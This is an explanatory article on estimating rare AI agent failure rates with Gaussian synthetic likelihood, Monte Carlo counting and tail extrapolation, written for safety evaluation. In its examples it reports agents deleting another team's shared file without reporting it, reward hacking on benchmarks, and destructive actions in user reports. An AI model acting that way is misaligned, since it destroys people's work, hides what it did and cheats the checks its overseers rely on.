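# Estimating rare AI agent failures with Gaussian synthetic likelihood

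## Rare agent failures and the difficulty of counting them

Gaussian synthetic likelihood is a method of statistical inference for systems that a computer can simulate but whose probabilities nobody can write as a formula. The statistician runs the simulation many times, reduces each run to a few summary numbers, fits a normal distribution (bell curve) to those numbers, and uses the fitted curve in place of the missing formula. The method might be useful for testing the safety of AI agents. Developers want to know how often an agent will do serious damage after its public release, but such damage may be too rare to appear in any test they can feasibly run.

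An agent here is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, for example by calling tools or editing files. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes tasks on which agents sometimes cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one mundane case, in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. An episode is one whole run like this, from the instruction to the last action.

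To learn before release how often such episodes will occur, a developer can make up thousands of plausible jobs of the kind users will bring, run the agent on each in a sandbox, and look at what it did. A large set of episodes built in this way to resemble real use is a simulated deployment. (Only the surroundings are simulated. The agent is the one that will ship.)

### What there is to estimate

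The failure rate, written p, is the probability that one episode, drawn from a stated distribution of use, contains the failure in question. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* likewise defines catastrophic risk as a probability over a named distribution of inputs. Both probabilities depend on the distribution as well as the model, so an agent has no single failure rate that applies to every mix of work. For example, in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of tests for agents that use tools, models that almost never exploited loopholes on the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants.

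In each episode, both the job and the agent's actions are random. The actions are random because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a list of weighted options. The failure rate p averages over both sources of randomness. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the input fixed and study only the randomness in the agent's output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how a query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, varies from query to query.

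Sometimes an episode can be given a severity score as well as a yes-or-no result. The score is a continuous measure of how close the episode came to failure, or how bad it was, and one can define failure as the score crossing a threshold. For the agent in the build cache, the score might be the number of megabytes of other people's work that it deleted, with failure at anything above 1,000. The probability of crossing the threshold is then the failure rate, provided that the threshold picks out exactly the episodes one would call failures. But it may miss some, such as an episode in which the agent does serious harm by deleting a two-kilobyte file of passwords and scores almost zero. In that case, even a good estimate of the probability of crossing the threshold would not be a good estimate of the failure rate.

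Yang and colleagues also argue that it is hard to score how close an agent came to failing. Whether an agent deleted important data is a yes-or-no matter, and that outcome can be used as the score, but it can't distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run. The ideal score would be the probability, given everything the agent has done so far, that the episode will end in failure. Computing it means summing over every way the episode could continue, and even for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. Before the first token, the ideal score is also the failure rate itself, so anyone who could compute the score would already know the rate they wanted to estimate.

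A decision about release usually depends on the chance of at least one failure in n episodes. If each episode fails independently with probability p, all n avoid failure with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, this chance is about 0.1% over a thousand episodes, 63% over a million, and more than 99.99% over ten million. When the probability varies between queries, Jones and colleagues replace the power with a product and call the result, 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), the aggregate risk.

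Independence is a substantive assumption here. Suppose that one hidden condition, present with probability p, makes every episode fail, and that no episode fails without it. The chance of at least one failure in a million episodes is then only p. A shared cause can also make a failure more likely than independence implies. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with two steps, each of which the agent completes with probability r when tested alone. The agent completes the whole task with probability r² if the steps are independent, but with probability r if a single hidden factor decides both, which is far larger when r is small.

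### The cost of counting

The obvious way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo, which means running the unmodified agent N times and counting the failures. The expected count is Np, and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the expected value) is √(Np(1 − p)). The relative error of the estimate is the standard deviation divided by the expected count, which is √((1 − p)/(Np)), or about 1/√(Np) when p is small. The precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. An error of 10% takes about a hundred failures, which requires about a million episodes at p = 10^-4 and about 10^11 at p = 10^-9.

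Tests with fewer samples often record no failures, which leaves no useful estimate of the failure probability. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives an example from engineering, where the true probability that a structure fails was about 1.5 × 10^-5. Of 30 repeated simulations with 16,000 samples each, 70% recorded no failure and so returned an estimate of zero. The other estimates were too high by a factor of about four or more, because the smallest possible nonzero estimate is one failure in 16,000 samples. Even with 64,000 samples, the expected number of failures was below one.

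A count of zero still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the probability that N episodes all finish without a failure is (1 − p)^N. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/N and lower still at higher rates, so those higher rates can be ruled out with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026), a method for estimating how many documents match a description, derives a bound in the same way but uses 10% instead of 5%, which gives about 2.3/N. Three thousand clean episodes therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million clean episodes, and a single failure among them would raise the bound to about 4.7/N.

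Bayesian statisticians get nearly the same figure from a posterior, the probability distribution of an unknown quantity given the data. If they start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and then see 1,000 episodes without a failure, the posterior puts 95% of its probability below 0.3%. The data rule out high rates but cannot distinguish one in ten thousand from one in a billion, so the relative plausibility of those two rates comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

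A clean record is also less reassuring if the agent can keep its progress between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four milestones, where the agent has failed all ten attempts at each milestone from a prepared state. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The forty failures support that claim for campaigns of up to 169 attempts at single milestones (185 with a computer-assisted bound) if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

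At four failure rates the arithmetic runs as follows, assuming independent episodes.

| Failure rate | Episodes for a 10% relative error | Clean episodes for a 95% bound at this rate | Chance that 1,000 test episodes contain a failure | Expected failures in a billion episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 | over 99.99% | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 | 9.5% | 100,000 |
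| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion | 0.0001% | 1 |

### Failures common enough to count

Some agent failures are common enough to measure by counting. For its reward-hacking benchmark, Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the share of runs in which each model cheated. Reward hacking means cheating to satisfy the scoring of a task without properly doing the job. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest, as Faisal reports, was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A one-in-a-million failure is 8,000 times rarer than the lowest of these rates, and a benchmark of this size would almost certainly record no instances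 of it.

Most available counts of agent failures outside the laboratory lack a denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving, of which 622 involve destructive actions. The reports are decent evidence that such failures happen, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many episodes had no failure.

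Counting failures also requires a person or a model to recognise each one. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute had a language model read the full record of each run and flag cheating. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. For very rare failures, false alarms distort the count more than missed cases do. If the agent fails in one episode in a million, a monitor that wrongly flags one clean episode in 10,000 raises about a hundred false alarms for every real failure, so the raw count mostly reflects the monitor's errors.

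The last column of the table shows why a one-in-a-million failure rate matters. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, add that safety training tends to make bad outputs improbable without eliminating them, so testing seldom finds them but mass use does. Yang and colleagues apply this to agents: if a billion users run them continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

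### Reading past the data

Because rare failures are so hard to count, one alternative is to measure ordinary episodes and calculate the probability of rare ones from those measurements. The normal distribution makes this easy because its mean (its centre) and standard deviation (its width) determine it completely. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. The formula also gives probabilities for the tails, the regions far from the centre, even if no one has ever observed a value that far out.

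Suppose severity scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, and failure begins at 67.5. That threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and in a normal distribution about one value in a million exceeds it. A few hundred episodes are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation reasonably well, whereas estimating the failure rate to 10% precision by counting failures would take a hundred million episodes. This method, called tail reading, fits a distribution to ordinary results and uses its formula to compute the probability of a value beyond them.

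The saving is very large, but it depends on the curve having the right shape where there are no data. Even if the shape is right, a small error in the fit can greatly change the estimate. If the true standard deviation in the example is 11 instead of 10, the failure rate is about eight times higher. If the shape is wrong, the error in the estimate has no obvious limit. Between three and six standard deviations, a normal tail shrinks by a factor of more than a million, while a tail whose probability falls with the cube of the distance shrinks by a factor of eight. The second tail is heavy, meaning that it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve. A few hundred ordinary episodes may contain little evidence to distinguish the two.

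Real data can also be skewed, with one tail longer than the other, as counts of rare failures always are. If p is one in ten thousand, about 90% of batches of 1,000 episodes contain no failure, and most of the rest contain one. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts 38% of its probability on a negative number of failures.

The estimated probability of a rare failure can depend heavily on the assumptions behind it. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe requires twenty features inside a model to be active at once, and each is active one time in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^-40, which is too small to confirm by counting. But the same measurements would imply a probability of one in a hundred if the features always activated together.

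Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes needed to count failures. It draws episodes from a changed model that fails more often and weights each one by how much more or less likely it was under the original model. It still has to find failures, whereas extrapolation does not. Jones and colleagues give the best reason to think extrapolation could work: a query whose sampled answers were all harmless still has some elicitation probability, which can be measured and projected. A test of a hundred harmless answers therefore yields a hundred useful numbers, where counting would record only zeros.

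Gaussian synthetic likelihood is attractive for much the same reason. It needs only simulations and a handful of summary numbers, and a developer with a simulated deployment has both. Whether it can estimate how often an agent will fail when none of the simulations contains a failure depends on how the normal curve is used. The method uses the curve to help find the parameter values at which a simulator best matches the observed data, and an error there makes the parameter estimates wrong. Reading a one-in-a-million probability off a fitted normal curve is a different use, and the result can be badly wrong even when every parameter is estimated correctly.

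## How Gaussian synthetic likelihood works

Wood (2010) introduced synthetic likelihood in *Statistical inference for noisy nonlinear ecological dynamic systems* to fit models of animal populations whose numbers fluctuate almost chaotically. Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that best account for the data. Statisticians usually judge how well parameter values do this by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given those values. For many simulators, nobody can compute the likelihood. For Wood's population models, even an exact likelihood would have been a poor guide to the parameters.

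### Why the exact likelihood fails near chaos

Wood tested the method on the Ricker map, a simple model of a population that breeds in separate generations. If one generation has size N, the next has size r × N × e^(−N) times a random shock. A small population grows by a factor of nearly r, and a large one crashes. Ecologists cannot see N directly, so they count some of the animals. The model treats each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of independent events) with mean φN. The unknown parameters are the growth rate r, the typical size σ of the shocks, and the scale φ.

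A tiny change in r soon produces a very different population history. Suppose there are no shocks and the population starts at N = 1. After eight generations, the population is 0.11 if r = 44.70 and 3.24 if r = 45.15, which is 1% higher. If φ is 10, the expected counts are about 1 and 32. The probability of counting exactly one animal in that generation is 0.37 under the first value of r and about 3 × 10^-13 under the second, so a 1% change in r changes the likelihood of a single count by a factor of more than a trillion.

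Adding the shocks back does not solve this problem. Wood argues that the joint probability of the counts and the shocks is even more sensitive than the system itself. That probability has many narrow peaks as the parameters vary, so the best parameters are hard to find, and the highest peak may be far from the true ones.

The two populations still have similar average sizes, they crash about as often, and the size of one generation predicts the next in much the same way. Wood therefore reduced each record to summary statistics that describe such features but not exactly when the peaks occur.

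Summary statistics can be necessary even when a simulator's dynamics are not chaotic. *Approximate methods for dynamic ecological models* (Fasiolo and Wood, 2015) gives the example of a forest simulator that grows individual trees. No simulated tree corresponds to a particular real tree, so ecologists compared the simulated forest with a real one in Ecuador using 112 aggregate statistics, such as biomass and growth rates. The same applies to a simulated deployment of an AI agent, because its episodes do not correspond to particular real ones.

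### The algorithm

Let θ stand for the simulator's unknown parameters, and let s be the list of d summary statistics computed from the real data. To evaluate the synthetic likelihood at one value of θ:

1. Run the simulator at θ to produce N_r independent replicates, each the same size as the real data set.
2. Reduce each replicate to its own list of d summary statistics, s_1, s_2, and so on up to s_{N_r}.
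3. Compute the mean of these lists, μ̂ = (1/N_r) Σ s_i.
4. Compute their covariance matrix, Σ̂ = (1/(N_r − 1)) Σ (s_i − μ̂)(s_i − μ̂)ᵀ, which records how much each statistic varies and how the statistics vary together.
5. Evaluate the normal density with this mean and covariance at the real summary s.

The logarithm of the result is

ℓ(θ) = −½ (s − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (s − μ̂) − ½ log det Σ̂ − (d/2) log 2π.

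The first term penalises the distance between the real summary and the average simulated one, measured in units of the simulations' spread. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ̂⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The second term penalises a setting whose simulations vary so widely that they would fit almost any real summary. It uses the determinant, det Σ̂, a single number that grows with the overall spread. The last term is the same for every θ and cancels in comparisons.

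In this invented example, a developer wants to adjust a simulated deployment until it matches logs of real use. The parameter θ is the probability that a simulated tool returns a malformed response, and the only summary statistic is the mean number of tool errors per episode. A batch of 150 real episodes has a mean of 1.30. The developer simulates 100 replicates of 150 episodes each at θ = 0.20 and another 100 at θ = 0.25. The replicate means average 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10 at θ = 0.20, and 1.28 with a standard deviation of 0.11 at θ = 0.25.

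At the first setting, θ = 0.20, the real value is two standard deviations above the mean, where the normal density is 0.54. At the second, θ = 0.25, it is 0.18 standard deviations above the mean, and the density is 3.57. The likelihood is therefore about 6.6 times higher at the second setting. If the developer had considered only these two settings and thought them equally plausible beforehand, the second would now have a probability of 87%. The factor of 6.6 is an estimate. It would fall to 5.1 if the standard deviation at θ = 0.20 came out as 0.11 instead of 0.10, and an error of that size is quite ordinary with 100 replicates.

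The developer would still have to obtain the probability of a rare failure from the adjusted simulator by some other means.

### Searching over many settings

With one or two parameters, a developer can simply repeat the calculation on a grid of values. With more, the usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible settings that spends more time where the fit is better. The common version starts at some θ and proposes a nearby setting θ*. It simulates N_r new replicates there and estimates the synthetic likelihood. If proposals in either direction are equally likely, the walk moves to θ* with probability

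min{1, [L(θ*) π(θ*)] / [L(θ) π(θ)]},

where L is the estimated synthetic likelihood and π is the prior, the plausibility of each setting before the data. Otherwise it stays put. In the example above, with equal priors, the walk would always accept a proposed move from 0.20 to 0.25 but would accept the reverse move only 15% of the time. After many steps, and once the early ones are discarded, the share of time that the walk has spent in any region estimates the posterior probability of that region.

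The method requires many simulations. In tests on a model of voles and weasels, Fasiolo and Wood took 25,000 steps with 1,000 replicates each, or 25 million simulated population records per data set. That is feasible when a record takes about a millisecond to simulate. A walk of only 10,000 steps, with the developer's 100 replicates of 150 episodes for each step, would need 150 million agent episodes. Plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10%.

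*Bayesian Synthetic Likelihood* (Frazier, Drovandi and Nott, 2023) describes several ways to search with fewer simulations, including reusing simulations from earlier steps and training a statistical model to predict the synthetic likelihood at new settings. Once such a model predicts well enough, the search needs no further simulations. An agent developer would almost certainly need a method like these.

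### Fits to animal populations

To fit the Ricker map, Wood used thirteen summary statistics:

- the mean population and the number of zero counts;
- six autocovariances, which measure how strongly counts vary and how they relate to counts up to five generations later;
- two coefficients from a regression that predicts each count from the one before;
- three coefficients that describe the distribution of changes between successive counts.

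Wood applied the method mainly to laboratory populations of blowflies, which the entomologist Alexander Nicholson had recorded in the 1950s. Ecologists had long argued over whether the populations repeatedly boomed and crashed because of their own dynamics or because random disturbances affected an otherwise stable population. Wood's fit favoured the flies' own dynamics. Fasiolo and Wood report that a later analysis using a particle filter found much more random noise in the same experiments and shifted the other parameter estimates towards stability.

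A particle filter estimates the likelihood of the full record by simulating many populations through time and keeping those that agree with each new count. Comparing it with synthetic likelihood shows what is lost by keeping only the summary statistics. Fasiolo and Wood ran both methods on 24 artificial vole records. The methods had similar errors for most of the nine parameters, but for the scale φ, whose true value was 100, the typical error was 16 with synthetic likelihood and 5 with the particle filter. Synthetic likelihood also underestimated φ on average. Even 17 summary statistics evidently did not capture all the information about φ.

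### The Bayesian version and the number of replicates

Wood used MCMC mainly to find the best-fitting parameters. Price, Drovandi, Lee and Nott (2018) treated the MCMC samples as draws from a Bayesian posterior and studied the results, in particular how they depend on N_r.

In theory at least, the average of the estimated likelihood depends on the number of replicates, N_r. The normal density is a nonlinear function of its mean and covariance, so errors in those two estimates do not cancel when the resulting densities are averaged. Suppose there is one summary statistic with a known standard deviation σ, and only its mean is estimated. The estimated mean has variance σ²/N_r across sets of replicates. Averaged over many sets, the estimated density is then a normal curve with variance σ²(1 + 1/N_r), slightly wider than the true one. With ten replicates, it is 5% too low at the centre and 44%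 too high three standard deviations out. With a hundred replicates, the errors are 0.5% and 4%. Estimating the covariance as well adds to the distortion.

MCMC with a noisy likelihood still samples from the intended posterior if the noise averages out to zero. Here it doesn't, so the walk samples from a posterior based on the widened density. *Bayesian model comparison with un-normalised likelihoods (2015)* points out that the method is therefore approximate even when the summaries are exactly normal.

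Price and colleagues removed this bias with a formula that Ghurye and Olkin had published in 1969. It combines the same replicates so that the estimate equals the true normal density on average, provided that N_r is greater than d + 3 and the summaries are normal. Under those conditions the posterior no longer depends on N_r. However, the formula can return exactly zero. With one summary statistic, this happens whenever the real value lies at least (N_r − 1)/√N_r estimated standard deviations from the simulated mean, which is 4.8 for 25 replicates and 9.9 for 100. A single estimate far from the centre may therefore be worthless. The formula also does not correct for summaries that are not normal.

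In practice the correction seems to matter little. According to Drovandi, Grazian and colleagues (2018), in *Approximating the Likelihood in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Price and colleagues found in extensive tests that the ordinary posterior hardly changed with N_r, as long as the simulator could reproduce the observed summary. The two versions were also about equally efficient. (Later theorems explain some of this insensitivity for large data sets.)

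The choice of N_r therefore mostly affects computing time. If N_r is too small, the walk sometimes lands on a setting whose likelihood has been greatly overestimated and then rejects nearly every proposal for a long time, but an unnecessarily large N_r slows every step. An, South and Drovandi (2022), in *BSL*, recommend choosing N_r so that repeated estimates of the log synthetic likelihood at a plausible setting have a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 2. More summary statistics require more replicates, because a covariance matrix for d statistics has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries. Wood's 13 statistics give 91 entries, and 145 statistics would give 10,585. Frazier and colleagues cite a result that N_r must grow at least with the square of d to control the noise, or in proportion to d if the statistics are first transformed to remove their correlations.

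The noise also depends on how far the real summary is from the simulated mean. For one normal statistic and 100 replicates, the estimated log density has a standard deviation of about 0.07 if the real value is at the simulated mean, 0.3 if it is two standard deviations away, and 1.8 if it is five away. An error of 1.8 in the log density changes the density by a factor of six. An and colleagues therefore advise starting the walk at a setting that already fits reasonably well. From a bad start, the real summary lies in the tail of the simulated distribution at every nearby setting, so each step of the walk relies on very noisy estimates. If the simulator cannot match the data at any setting, this problem persists throughout the walk, and statisticians have developed robust versions of the method for that case.

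### Comparison with approximate Bayesian computation

The main alternative is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which also needs only a simulator and summary statistics. In its simplest form, ABC draws parameter settings from the prior, simulates one data set at each, and keeps the settings whose summaries fall within some tolerance of the real ones. It does not assume a normal distribution, so it can cope with skewed or lumpy summaries. But the user has to choose a tolerance and a distance measure, and close matches become very rare when there are many summaries. Synthetic likelihood avoids both choices because the simulated covariance matrix sets the scale. Drovandi and colleagues report that it became increasingly efficient relative to ABC on a toy problem once there were more than two summary statistics, and that it also did better in a study of spreading cells that used 145. However,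 synthetic likelihood assumes that the summaries are normally distributed, and Fasiolo and Wood warn that the effect of this assumption may be hard to quantify. Haran, Kang and Park (2026) note in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* that neither method would give the exact posterior even with unlimited running time. For that, ABC would need a tolerance of zero, and synthetic likelihood would need normal summaries.

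### Checking that the summaries are normal

Many summary statistics are averages, and the central limit theorem makes averages of many independent or weakly dependent values approximately normal. The number of values needed depends on the statistic. Ten were too few in an example by Fasiolo and Wood. They drew ten waiting times from an exponential distribution with rate 1 and estimated the rate as one divided by the average waiting time. The distribution of this estimate has a long right tail, and the synthetic likelihood they computed from it was far from the true likelihood.

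The error is much worse in the tail. The estimated rate has mean 1.11 and standard deviation 0.39, and a normal curve with those values gives a probability of less than one in a million that the estimate exceeds 3, when the true probability is about one in 420. With so few summaries, a simple transformation such as taking logarithms can fix the problem, but Fasiolo and Wood point out that normality is hard to assess or improve when there are many summaries.

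The standard check, which Wood used, reduces each replicate to one number, the squared distance

D² = (s_i − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (s_i − μ̂).

If the summaries are jointly normal and there are enough replicates, these distances very nearly follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal values. The user sorts the distances and plots them against the values expected under that distribution. Points along the diagonal indicate a good fit.

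The function checkNorm in synlik, an R package for synthetic likelihood, draws this plot from 1,000 replicates by default and reports what share of the points lie far from the line. According to the package manual, Fasiolo and Wood (2018), *Synthetic Likelihood Methods for Intractable Likelihoods*, departures at the right-hand end mean that the normal curve fits the tail badly, but for synthetic likelihood "this is of little consequence". The function draws a second plot that rescales all the summaries to standard normal values, but according to the manual it has little power unless there are many summaries.

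The manual's advice makes sense for estimating parameters but would be dangerous for estimating tail probabilities. At a good parameter setting, the real summary falls somewhere in the middle of the simulated ones, and the method uses only the density there. Suppose a statistic is normal except that one replicate in 10,000 lands far above the rest, beyond 4.75 standard deviations. About 90% of checks with 1,000 replicates would contain no such value, and their plots would show no problem. The density in the middle would be wrong by only about 0.01%, so parameter estimates would hardly change. But a normal curve fitted to the ordinary replicates would put the chance of exceeding 4.75 standard deviations at one in a million, when the true chance is a hundred times higher.

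More replicates would help, but the user would need several million to see even a handful of values beyond the one-in-a-million point, and each replicate is a whole batch of episodes. The check also applies only at the value of θ where the user ran it. Summaries that look normal at one value may be far from normal at another, and the walk visits thousands of values.

### Recent uses

Statisticians still use the method and maintain software for it. CRAN's *Bayesian Synthetic Likelihood* (2026), the manual for an R package updated in June 2026, covers the ordinary and unbiased versions, a semi-parametric version for summaries that are not normally distributed, and a robust version for simulators that cannot match the data.

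A medical application of synthetic likelihood somewhat resembles estimating failure rates. Researchers often publish how well a treatment worked in subgroups of a clinical trial, such as heavier patients, but keep individual patients' characteristics private. Campbell, Margossian and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Disregard the Data for Lack of a Likelihood*, used synthetic likelihood to recover some of the missing information in a network of four trials of drugs for plaque psoriasis, a skin disease. At each step of the walk, their program fills in plausible patient characteristics many times. It computes the subgroup results from each completed data set, fits a normal distribution to them, and evaluates that distribution at the published results. This brought the estimates substantially closer to what complete records would have given.

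The first example is small enough to follow by hand. It uses 120 values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 1. The statistician sees only ten of the values but also knows what proportion of all 120 exceed 2. With the ten values alone, the 95% interval for the mean is 3.51 times as wide as it would be with complete data. Synthetic likelihood also uses the proportion, which reduces that ratio to 1.28 with just 25 replicates at each step.

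A failure rate is the same kind of statistic as the proportion of values above a threshold. The normal curve suits that proportion here because values above 2 are common, making up about 16% of the total, or 17 of the 110 unseen values, give or take four. If only one value in 10,000 exceeded the threshold, there would be a 76% chance that none of the 25 replicates contained an unseen value above it. Every replicate would then give the same proportion, the estimated variance would be zero, and the program would have no normal curve to evaluate.

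## Ways to pose an agent's failure rate as a synthetic-likelihood problem

To apply synthetic likelihood to an agent, a developer has to choose what the unknown parameter θ represents and which statistics summarise the data. The obvious choice is to let θ be the failure rate p and summarise each batch of episodes by its number of failures. A developer with severity scores might instead fit a normal distribution to them and compute the probability that a score crosses the failure threshold. Alternatively, θ could describe the conditions the agent will meet after release, such as how often its tools break, and the developer could calculate the failure rate from those. Synthetic likelihood has an advantage over simpler methods only in this last case.

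### Treating the failure rate as the unknown

Suppose that an agent has run N independent episodes and failed in k of them. The probability of this result is given by the binomial formula,

[N! / (k! (N − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(N − k),

which anyone can evaluate at any p. Synthetic likelihood would only replace this known probability with an estimate of it. The replicates would not even involve the agent. To simulate 1,000 episodes at a candidate rate of one in ten thousand, the program tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and counts.

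The same is true of the introductory example by Campbell and colleagues, in which the statistician knows what proportion of 120 values exceed 2. The candidate mean directly determines the probability that each unseen value exceeds 2, so the number that exceed 2 is also binomial. Their program took 131.5 seconds with synthetic likelihood and about 3 seconds when it ignored the proportion. The longer running time is reasonable in an example meant to explain the method, but a developer who only wants a failure rate has no reason to accept it.

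When failures are rare, every simulated replicate can have a failure count of zero. With ten replicates of 1,000 episodes each and p = 10^-4, the probability of this is (1 − 10^-4)^10,000, or about 0.37. The estimated variance is then zero and the synthetic likelihood is undefined. With a hundred replicates, this happens only about once in 22,000 attempts at p = 10^-4, but it still happens 90% of the time at p = 10^-6. Adding a small constant to the variance prevents the error, but the constant then determines the likelihood. If the real count and all the simulated counts are zero, the density is 4 with a constant of 0.01 and 40 with a constant of 0.0001.

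*A review of Approximate Bayesian Computation methods via density estimation* (Grazian and Fan, 2019) suggests that the normal approximation may be reasonable for averages over large samples. For a count of rare failures, whether it is reasonable depends more on the expected number of failures, here 0.1, than on the number of episodes.

With unlimited replicates the variance is no longer a problem, and one can calculate exactly how much error remains. Suppose that the real test recorded no failures, and write λ = Np for the expected number. When p is small, the count has mean λ and a variance that is almost exactly λ. The true probability of seeing no failures is then e^(−λ). Synthetic likelihood uses the density at zero of a normal curve with mean and variance λ:

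(2πλ)^(−1/2) exp(−(0 − λ)² / (2λ)) = (2πλ)^(−1/2) exp(−λ/2).

If every value of λ was equally plausible beforehand, each of these two functions is also the posterior density of λ. The exact one is an exponential distribution with 95% of its probability below 3.00, and this bound is the rule of three. The normal version is a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has 95% of its probability below 3.84. After 1,000 clean episodes, a developer using the normal version would therefore report an upper bound of 0.38% instead of the correct 0.30%.

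The normal version overstates the upper bound because exp(−λ/2) falls more slowly than exp(−λ). It is less cautious about the posterior median, which it puts at 0.45 instead of the correct 0.69, because the factor λ^(−1/2) concentrates probability near zero. The error in the bound shrinks as failures accumulate. With one observed failure, the normal version gives 5.4 and the exact calculation gives 4.7. With ten, they give 17.4 and 17.0.

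The usual error bar for a test score also relies on a normal curve, but it errs in the opposite direction. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, so when that rate is zero, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this with a benchmark of 20 questions about tool use. Synthetic likelihood avoids the problem because it recalculates the variance at each candidate rate. The Wilson score interval, which the paper recommends as one alternative, also avoids it. After N episodes without a failure, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 3.84/(N + 3.84), practically the same as the synthetic-likelihood bound, and it requires no simulation.

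Bowyer and colleagues consider ordinary error bars adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. That is reasonable for accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the paper's simulations, but thousands of episodes can be far too few for a rare failure. At p = 10^-4, 74% of tests with 3,000 episodes record no failures and produce an interval that misses the true rate, so a 95% error bar would contain the true rate only 26% of the time. The developer should instead use the exact posterior. For k failures in N episodes and a flat prior, this is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + N − k, which standard software can evaluate in one line.

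### Fitting the curve to severity scores

Severity scores avoid the problem of zero variance because they differ from episode to episode even when nothing fails. A developer can compute their mean m and standard deviation s, and then estimate the failure rate as

p̂ = 1 − Φ((c − m)/s),

where c is the failure threshold and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. This borrows the normal fit from synthetic likelihood, but it is tail reading and not likelihood inference, because there is no observed summary at which to evaluate the density.

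Another difference is that synthetic likelihood fits the curve to summaries of whole batches, while tail reading fits it to single episodes. The central limit theorem often makes batch summaries roughly normal, but no theorem makes the severity of one episode normal. Averaging the scores within each batch would not help, because the curve would then estimate the chance that a batch's average passes the failure threshold, and a batch can easily contain a failure while its average stays far below the threshold. In the earlier example, scores had mean 20 and standard deviation 10, and failure began at 67.5. Averages of 100 episodes would have a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold would lie 47.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the fitted curve would give a probability of about 10^-492 that a batch averages more than 67.5.

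One can construct a genuine synthetic-likelihood problem from the same scores. The simulator draws each score from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, and the summaries are the average and standard deviation of the real scores. For large batches these summaries are close to normal, and the method should recover both parameters well. But the failure-rate estimate would still depend on the separate assumption that individual scores are normal. Suppose they instead follow a bell-shaped but heavy-tailed t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation. With enough data the method would still estimate the mean and standard deviation correctly, but it would put the failure rate at one in a million when the true rate was about one in 1,200.

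If the scores are normal, estimating the failure rate from the tail of the fitted distribution works fairly well. With 300 episodes, a 95% interval around an estimate of one in a million runs from about one in 7.5 million to one in 150,000. That range is wide, but recording only that none of the 300 episodes failed, without scoring them, would show only that the rate is below 1%. However, a likelihood for the parameters cannot show whether the scores are normal beyond the observed range.

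### Estimating the conditions of use

The developer has the agent but doesn't know the conditions it will work under, such as what users will ask for, how clearly they will explain it, and how often tools will return errors. A short list of parameters θ can describe these conditions, as the rate of malformed tool responses did in the earlier example. Here the likelihood really is unavailable, because each episode depends on long exchanges between the agent, simulated users and tools.

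The data would be aggregate figures from real logs, such as the average number of tool errors per episode, the average number of user turns and the share of conversations that end with a transfer to a person. Developers can often share totals like these when privacy rules keep the conversations themselves confidential. Each figure is an average of common events over many episodes, so a normal approximation is plausible. The procedure would be as follows:

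1. Compute the summaries from the logs of an agent that is already in use.
2. Run that same agent in the simulator at many values of θ, and use synthetic likelihood to obtain a posterior for θ.
3. Put the new agent in the simulator and estimate its failure rate, p(failure | θ), at values drawn from the posterior.
4. Average the results, which gives P(failure | s) = ∫ p(failure | θ) π(θ | s) dθ, where s is the list of real summaries and π(θ | s) is the posterior.

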